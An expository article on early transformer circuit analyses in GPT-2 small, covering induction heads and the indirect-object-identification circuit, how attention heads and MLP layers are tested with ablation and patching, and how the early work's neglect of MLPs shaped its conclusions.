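# Attention heads and neglected MLPs in early transformer circuit analyses

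## Transformer components and how circuits are found

Circuit analysis explains a language model's behaviour by identifying the internal components that produce it. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and looks for a small set of components that produces it. Those components and the connections between them form the circuit. Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

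Transformers such as GPT-2 have two kinds of working parts, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers. The best-known early circuit in GPT-2 small, for the Mary and John task, includes only attention heads. Later studies of number comparison, arithmetic and factual recall found that MLP layers performed much or most of the decisive computation. Judging whether the early analyses missed something requires knowing what each part can do and how researchers test for it.

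### Inside one layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of the earlier layers. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

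An attention head reads from some positions and writes to another. Leaving aside a normalisation step, its output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The numbers $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern: for each position $i$, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, adding up to one. The head computes them by matching a "query" vector at $i$ against a "key" vector at each $j$. The matrix product $W_O W_V$ is the output map, which fixes what the head extracts from a position and in what form it writes it down. So the pattern settles where to read and the output map settles what to write, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A previous-token head, for example, puts nearly all its weight on $j = i-1$ and thereby copies something about each token onto the one after it. If one holds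 the pattern fixed, the head is a purely linear function of the stream, which makes it fairly easy to analyse. The heads of a layer also run independently and their outputs add, so a researcher can take them one at a time.

An MLP layer works on a single position. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it as a sum over its neurons:

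$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n f(x \cdot k_n)\, v_n$$

Neuron $n$ takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input direction $k_n$, applies a nonlinear function $f$, and scales its fixed output direction $v_n$ by the resulting activation, which varies with the prompt. Because $f$ is nonlinear, a neuron can respond strongly to two features together when neither would suffice alone. The nonlinearity also makes MLPs harder to analyze, because one cannot multiply the weights straight through the layer as one can with a head whose attention pattern is fixed.

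Tokens interact in a transformer's attention layers but not in its MLP layers (*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, 2025). If the name "Mary" near the start of a sentence is to affect the prediction at its end, at least one attention head has to carry that information there. The routing view builds on this fact and holds that attention moves information between positions, while MLPs transform it in place. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a recent version, in which heads carry information across residual streams and MLP layers process, refine and enrich it within one. The architecture doesn't fully imply this division, because a head's output map also transforms what it copies, and working out where to read is itself a computation. The view also leaves open which part matters more for a given task, since one behaviour may depend on finding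 the right word and another on how that word is processed afterwards.

### The sizes of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has a residual stream 768 numbers wide and 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which identified the circuit for the Mary and John task, describes each head as having four 768 by 64 weight matrices, so the 12 heads in a layer have 4 × 768² weights. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. Each neuron has an input and an output direction of 768 numbers each, so the MLP has 8 × 768² weights, twice as many as the heads.

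| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in one layer | 4 × 768² ≈ 2.4 million | 8 × 768² ≈ 4.7 million |
| Weights in all 12 layers | about 28 million | about 57 million |
| Large units | 144 heads | 12 MLP layers |
| Small units | | 36,864 neurons |

MLPs therefore hold two thirds of the weights in the layers. The whole model has about 124 million parameters, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), and nearly all of the 39 million outside the layers are embeddings for its 50,257 vocabulary tokens. This is consistent with a model in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), which has the same configuration but a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, and about 86 million parameters.

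In GPT-2 small, one attention head has as many weights as 128 MLP neurons, and one MLP layer has as many weights as 24 heads. A person can look through the attention patterns of all 144 heads in an afternoon. Geva and colleagues had graduate students label what individual neurons' output directions stood for, which took an average of 8.5 minutes per neuron. At that rate, labeling every neuron in GPT-2 small would take about 5,200 hours.

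### Measuring what a component does

Most measurements start from a score for how well the model does the task. For the Mary and John sentence, this is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences; on a single prompt, that would mean odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probabilities or accuracy. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component adds its own share to the difference (up to a final normalisation), and a component that raises both logits equally doesn't change it. However, damage to the model can look like an improvement if it lowers the wrong name's logit.

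The crudest test of a component is to remove it and measure how the score changes. Zero ablation does this by setting the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. If a head writes a name into the residual stream, averaging over sentences with unrelated names removes the information about which name it was but keeps the information that there was a name.

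What an ablation tests therefore depends on the reference set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer compiled by software from a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries nothing useful except the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Zeroing that connection destroys information the program needs, but replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, so whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the test. Mean ablation will likewise make a component look unnecessary if it does the same necessary job on every prompt in the reference set.

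Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with its value from a specific second prompt. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's output with the saved value, and check how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where the difference between the two prompts matters, but not where the model handles what they share, such as the need to answer with a place.

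Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show that the results of patching depend heavily on its direction. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in its first layer copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". No other heads or neurons matter. If one runs the model on "Nobel Peace" and overwrites the head, the neuron or the embeddings with values from random words ("noising"), the answer breaks in each case, so all three are necessary. If one starts from random words and restores clean values one at a time ("denoising"), only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because its clean value already contains the result of everything before it. If a circuit instead has two interchangeable components, noising either one alone does no harm, but denoising either one is enough to restore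 the answer.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports an experiment with the same structure, on how a language model reconstructs a word from two tokens. The experiment uses pairs of words with the same first token. Patching the attention output from one word's run into the other's closed 1% of the gap between successful and failed reconstruction, while patching the MLP output closed 53%. The routing view would predict this result, because the heads had delivered nearly the same information in both runs and the MLP combined it with a second token that differed.

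Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component at once. Path patching changes it only along chosen routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Writing out the computation and giving every occurrence of the input its own label produces

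$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each of the four labels marks one route from input to output. Swapping in a different prompt at $x_3$ alone tests the route through both layers, and swapping at $x_1$ alone tests whether $f_0$ affects the output without going through $f_1$. If $f_0$ is the head from the Nobel example and $f_1$ is the neuron, the swap at $x_3$ stops the model from predicting "Prize", and the swap at $x_1$ has no effect.

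In standard terminology, the head has no direct effect on the output but a large indirect effect through later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) computes the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. However, what counts as direct is partly a convention. Wang and colleagues, who introduced path patching, count a head's paths through MLPs as direct.

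The logit lens needs no second prompt. It applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to show which vocabulary tokens the vector favours. For one neuron in GPT-2, the top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Geva and colleagues sampled 120 neurons and had annotators look for a common theme among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each. About 37% of the tokens fitted a theme, against 16% for random vectors. For the combined output of a whole MLP layer, the share fell to about 12% once they excluded function words and punctuation. The lens therefore reveals little about MLPs at the level of whole layers, where a search takes the least compute. It also detects only direct effects, so it would miss the head in the Nobel example. Where it does apply, it seems dependable enough. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeats the lens readings with path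 patching in an appendix and finds differences mainly in size.

All of these help to find a circuit. Faithfulness tests the finished article. One ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the full model's performance survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%$$

The Mary and John circuit kept 3.10 of the original logit difference of 3.56, or 87%. This score depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues re-tested it with other reasonable settings, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, as Wang and colleagues had done, or using values from single prompts instead of averages. Some settings gave much lower scores, and one gave a median well above 100%.

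### What a search is allowed to find

For each of these tests, the researcher chooses which components to run it on. Miller and colleagues tabulated these choices for several well-known circuits. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues searched over heads, while the greater-than study searched over heads and MLPs. ACDC, an early automated search method, also searched over both. Elhage and colleagues, who had made much less progress with MLP layers, mostly studied models without them.

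A search can't find a component that isn't on its list of candidates, however much that component contributes to the output. A heads-only search on the Nobel example returns one previous-token head. The model still outputs "Prize" when all the other heads are ablated, so the one-head circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score, but this is because the neuron that produces the answer was left running. Likewise, Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs, so the 87% score for the Mary and John circuit measures their heads together with all 12 MLP layers.

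Researchers who include MLPs must also decide how finely to divide them. *MechRL* (2026) treats GPT-2 small as a graph of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers and calls the granularity "a modelling choice". *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that treating whole blocks as units can hide which neurons are responsible. The word "neuron" can also mislead. By default, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, scores the residual stream dimensions that an MLP reads and writes. Users have to select the MLP's hidden units, which are what most researchers mean by neurons.

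How a model is divided into components greatly affects the circuits found. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits in five models on six tasks, once using heads and whole MLP blocks as components and once using MLP neurons. They extracted a circuit for each prompt, then collected the components that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts. With heads and whole MLP blocks, these recurring components made up a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were far more specific to their task, and the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of each prompt's circuit.

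MLP blocks took up a large share of the coarse circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, they make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and in the two Gemma 2 models, one scoring method produced circuits that were more than 90% MLP blocks. Their size may partly explain this, since a block with thousands of neurons has more chances to matter than a single head. The two scoring methods also agreed poorly on which components belonged in the circuits. The neuron-level search covered only MLP neurons, so it could not have found any attention heads.

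## Induction heads in models without MLPs

When Wang and colleagues traced the Mary and John circuit, they left the MLPs running but did not search them. Elhage and colleagues had earlier left MLPs out entirely, training transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. In the two-layer models they found the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Wang and colleagues later found induction heads in the Mary and John circuit too.

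### Reading a model as a sum of paths

Without MLPs, a transformer is almost linear. Apart from normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues set aside, the only nonlinear step left is the one that computes the attention patterns. One can get round that by running the model twice, recording every head's pattern on the first run and holding the patterns at those values on the second. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so one can multiply out the layers and get a sum. For a one-layer model, the logits at position $i$ are

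$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the output matrix and $h$ runs over the heads. Each term is a path from an input token to the prediction. The first path bypasses the heads, so it can only encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path goes through one head. The four matrices along it multiply out to a table showing how much attending to any given token raises the logit of any other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries per head. Nobody can read all of that, but one can look up the largest entries, and in one model 10 of the 12 heads turned out to be mostly copying the tokens they attended to.

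A second table, just as large, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. Together the two tables describe patterns such as "keep … in mind", where a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". They also predict mistakes. If a single head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it writes depends on "keep" and not on the word in between. Elhage and colleagues often saw these errors. An MLP neuron that responded to "keep" and "in" together could correct this one, so removing the MLPs simplifies the analysis partly by removing an ability that ordinary models have.

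With two layers of 12 heads each, the expansion has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues ablated all the two-head paths together and found they made little difference to the model's predictions, which left 25 paths to study.

An MLP would block this expansion. Suppose a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and two paths contribute 2 and −3 to that input. The total is −1, so the neuron is off, although the first path alone would have turned it on. Each path's effect depends on the other, so it cannot be read from the weights alone. One can still multiply out the weights up to the neuron's input and, in the last layer, from its output to the logits.

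### How an induction head works

A first-layer head's attention depends on comparing the current token with each earlier one. To continue a repeated sequence, the head would also need information about the token before each of those earlier tokens, which requires a second layer. In "red fox saw red", a model that detects the repetition should predict "fox". The model makes this prediction in four steps.

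1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity onto the next position. The residual stream at "fox" now also contains the information that "red" came before.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from this copied information, so every key is shifted by one position.
3. Its query at the last position comes from the current token, "red". This matches the key at "fox", and the head puts most of its attention there.
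4. Its output map copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "fox".

| Position | Token | Key for the induction head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | fox | red |
| 3 | saw | fox |
| 4 | red | saw |

If no key matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head affects the second head's keys. Holding the attention patterns fixed hides this link, so they expanded the attention scores into paths as well.

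None of the four steps depends on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fit the explanation, since the matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if they map tokens to themselves. A software bug affected one diagram of which heads feed into which. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is somewhat larger than the minimal pair.

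### Why they left out the MLPs

Earlier circuit research had studied image-recognition networks, which have no attention heads of this kind, so Elhage and colleagues wanted to work out the new problems that heads posed. Considering heads alone allowed a more elegant treatment. They also reported much less success in understanding MLP layers. The first two reasons are good grounds for starting with attention. The third reflects what researchers could understand, and is not evidence of which components a model relies on.

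They found it hard even to form hypotheses about what most neurons did, though they had some reason to expect neurons to be easy to interpret. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage training to align features (directions that each represent one recognisable property of the input) with individual neurons. Neurons about 5% of the way through the model were an exception, and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

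A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a high activation doesn't reveal which of them is present. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features across shared neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the first feature activates only neuron 1, the second only neuron 2, and the third both. Someone looking at neuron 1 alone can't tell the first feature from the third. The model can use this scheme as long as the first two features rarely occur together, because together they would look like the third. Transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers, were a later attempt to recover interpretable units.

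A head can also have several unrelated functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to an earlier one. The paper also reports that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general. Heads may therefore have looked simple in 2021 partly because the models studied were tiny.

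Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLPs "a major weakness of our work". MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer's layers, so an analysis of attention can cover at most a third. They expected the true share to be smaller because many heads interact with MLPs. They still argued that ordinary transformers contain some circuits made up only of heads and embeddings, which their methods could explain.

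### Induction heads in models with MLPs

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined a more ambitious hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, at the 500th and 50th tokens. Their 34 models included small ones of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and full-scale ones, all with MLPs, of up to 13 billion parameters.

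Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer the induction heads in models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. This test can identify induction heads in any model, but a head can pass it regardless of whether earlier heads or MLPs supplied the information it matches on.

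| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large, with MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Ablating these heads in small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues called this "only suggestive" evidence that the heads were the main mechanism. In an attention-only model, in-context learning must be essentially a sum of contributions from heads. In a model with MLPs, it can also come from interactions between heads and MLPs, and ablating the heads removes those contributions too. Similarly, ablating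 the previous-token head in the "Nobel Peace" example removes "Prize", although a neuron produces it.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models, where a complete set would have taken a lot of compute. Their evidence for these models was mostly about timing. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), and induction heads appeared in the same window. This would be unlikely to happen by chance across so many models. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that models might be learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. They also had at most 15 training snapshots for the large models.

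An experiment on architecture gives better support, at least for small models. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the previous token's key into the current token's key, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training. So the ability to form induction heads seems to be enough to produce the jump in in-context learning. They rated this as weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms might also contribute.

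Some heads in the largest model did more than copy. One, in layer 7 of 40, attended to the matching word in another language during translation. It scored 0.85 for matching on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying, and it did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process its output further. They did not trace that processing, which could involve MLPs.

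GPT-2 also seems to build induction heads in a second way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and that the induction head then attends one position later. This version also requires only attention heads, but it needs position information in the residual stream, where their own models did not include it.

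### What later work says about the MLPs

Later research has mostly supported the original account of literal copying. It also suggests that MLPs contribute before the induction head, by supplying the information it matches on, and after it, by strengthening the prediction.

Induction heads are clearly important in ordinary models with MLPs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zeroing all the induction heads in three language models as they learned to predict synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extends Elhage and colleagues' measure of composition to every head and neuron, and recovers the known induction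 circuits from the strongest connections between heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating one group of closely connected heads, including all five induction heads, eliminated 94.7% of in-context copying. Both experiments show that the heads are necessary, but not that they are sufficient, because the MLPs were running throughout.

Whether induction needs an MLP may depend on the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer model trained to look up the label that followed an item earlier in the prompt. The MLPs were removed as "neither necessary nor useful". *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) instead analyses sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones, and proves that training produces a generalised induction head, in which a feed-forward layer works together with attention.

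Natural language often requires looser matching. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". As in the two-layer models, earlier heads copied information about "Aunt" onto "Sally". But the later heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because of a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped copying and suggested generic aunt names instead.

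Luger and colleagues found a similar head that matches on rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. "Gleam" takes up two tokens, and neither token's embedding alone gives its sound, so earlier layers have to work it out. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified heads that copy whole words as units, alongside the ones that copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Here too, the model must first assemble the word from its tokens, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* traced much of that assembly to MLPs. The four-step mechanism still describes how these heads find and copy a match, but it does not explain how the model computes the features they match on. It remains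 unclear how much of that computation happens in MLPs and how much in earlier heads.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) provides the best evidence for MLPs acting after the heads. Doan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples of letter or word sequences, some with a pattern such as "XHXH" and some without, and asked it to label another. They identified "repetition neurons", MLP neurons that become more active once a text starts repeating itself. Zeroing up to 250 of these in the last fifth of the layers, out of nearly 459,000 neurons in the model, cut recall on patterned sequences by up to 60%. Zeroing three or more induction heads cut it by about 76% on the letter tasks. Doan and colleagues suggest that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which promote repetition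 in the output. However, zeroing the neurons also made the model better at recognising sequences without a pattern, so part of the drop in recall may come from the model choosing the "no pattern" label more often.

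## The indirect object identification circuit

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues extended circuit analysis from small attention-only models to GPT-2 small, which has 12 MLP layers. They wanted to explain one natural language behaviour from the input tokens to the prediction. They chose a task they called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

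In this sentence "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" is the subject. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates for such sentences and filled them with random English first names, places and objects, each one token long. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of these sentences. The indirect object's average probability was 49%, and its logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's.

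A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

The team chose the task partly because it has such a solution. In a companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, they call this "streetlight interpretability" and say the task is probably unrepresentative of what people would want to understand about a model. The task also favours attention heads, because the answer is already in the prompt and the model has to find and copy it.

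### The 26 heads

The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence, they pass information on as follows.

1. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went".
2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", using the information that the previous-token heads put there. Both classes write down where the first "John" was.
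3. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward.
4. Name mover heads, also at "to", use it in their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", which leaves "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

The other two classes also act at the last token. Negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when they are wrong. Backup name movers mostly matter when the regular name movers are missing.

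In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The last column gives the circuit's logit difference after Wang and colleagues removed the whole class. With all 26 heads, the logit difference is 3.10.

| Class | Heads | Logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 |
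| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | two in layer 9 (9.0, 9.7), four in layer 10 (10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10) and two in layer 11 (11.2, 11.9) | not listed |

The S-inhibition heads are the hinge of the circuit, and Wang and colleagues examined closely what they write. It could be the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). To separate the two, they altered the sentences so that one signal pointed the wrong way or at an unrelated name, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the altered sentences into the original run. A simple sum fitted the results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

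$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, unrelated or inverted name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. With both signals inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Patching from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference unchanged, so the position signal seems to be relative, a pointer from the second "John" back to the first. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model computes the pointer.

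Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Patching each head's route to the logits identified the three name movers and the two negative ones. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, which gave the four S-inhibition heads, then for heads that affect what those read, and so on back to the previous-token heads. They found the backup name movers by accident. When they knocked out all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They added the eight strongest of these, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. The boundary of the circuit is therefore somewhat unclear, and they count 28 heads in the abstract listed by the conference that published the paper.

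### How well the circuit passed its tests

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They had first averaged over ordinary IOI sentences. According to the companion post, knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads then had little effect. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that a name was repeated, which these heads were supposed to supply.

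The circuit got its faithfulness score of 87% with the better reference set. But an incomplete circuit can also score well. A cut-down version with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, each able to produce the answer alone, where a researcher who found only one would still get a perfect faithfulness score.

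They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit $C$ contains everything that the model $M$ uses, the two should still behave alike after losing the same set of heads $K$. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every $K$ within the circuit. There are too many possible sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes gave small scores. But when Wang and colleagues built up sets one head at a time, choosing heads that increased the score, it reached 3.09, which is also 87% of the original logit difference. So there are sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently. One of them consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. These sets cut across the classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing.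 The circuit did no better on this search than the cut-down version with 13 heads.

The circuit's performance also varies widely between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the share of the logit difference it recovered could vary by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of sentences, and reached tens of thousands of percent in a few extreme cases. The circuit did systematically better when the subject's name came first. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

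A more practical test went better. If the model works by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second mention of John, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then ranked the subject above the indirect object 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. Adding a third mention of the subject instead did not increase the error rate, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing about the circuit.

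### MLPs as wires

None of the tests on the circuit could have revealed a missing MLP, because Wang and colleagues knocked out only heads. The 87% score measures the 26 heads, which have about 5 million weights in total, together with all 12 MLPs, which have about 57 million. In the completeness test, both $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ contain all 12 MLPs, so leaving the MLPs out of the explanation can't make it look incomplete. The gap of 3.09 must come from heads outside the circuit.

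Wang and colleagues used a form of path patching that treats the MLPs as part of the links between heads. They measured a sending head's effect on a receiving head in three steps.

1. They ran the model on the original sentence, but took the sender's output from the sentence with three different names. They froze every other head at its original output, so that the change could not travel through a third head.
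2. They let the MLPs between the two heads recompute their outputs from the changed residual stream, and recorded the input that the receiver would get.
3. They ran the model on the original sentence once more, gave the receiver this input, and measured the fall in logit difference.

Whatever the MLPs did with the sender's output in the second step counted as part of the link. In this scheme, MLPs connect nodes but can't be nodes themselves. Each layer of GPT-2 small has its MLP after its heads, so a signal from duplicate token head 0.1 to S-inhibition head 8.10 can pass through eight MLPs, and one from name mover 9.9 to the logits can pass through three. Path patching doesn't require MLPs to be treated this way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any kind of component, and *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* used it with MLPs as nodes.

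An invented example shows how this affects the credit each component gets. Suppose a head writes 1 unit in favour of "Mary" into the residual stream, and a later MLP responds by writing another 2 units, for a logit difference of 3. Without the head's output, the MLP would write nothing.

| Intervention | Head writes | MLP writes | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch the head and recompute the MLP | 0 | 0 | 3 |
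| Patch the head and freeze the MLP | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch the MLP only | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues' method corresponds to the second row. It attributes all 3 units to the head, although the MLP wrote 2 of them. This number correctly measures how much depends on the head, but it is misleading if read as the head's own contribution, or if one assumes that knowing what the head does is enough to explain all 3 units. The method can also understate the head's contribution if an MLP cancels part of the head's output.

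There is separate evidence that the name movers themselves favour the right name. Wang and colleagues compared each head's output with the direction in the output matrix that raises a given name's logit. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. Later MLPs don't affect this comparison, but it doesn't show how much of the name movers' effect on the logits is their own and how much comes from the MLPs after them.

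The evidence for the links in the middle of the circuit is weaker. Attention patterns show that the S-inhibition heads read from the second "John", and patching shows that what they read there depends on the duplicate token and induction heads. But an MLP at that token could have turned the earlier heads' output into the position signal, and the results would look the same.

The test of whether name movers copy names also involves an MLP. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied the head's output map and the model's output matrix, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test started from the sum of the embedding, the output of the first layer's heads and the output of MLP0, whereas Elhage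 and colleagues' tables for one-layer models started from the embedding itself. The result therefore shows that name movers can copy a name from this sum, but leaves open whether they could copy it from the embedding alone, and so whether MLP0 is part of the copying mechanism.

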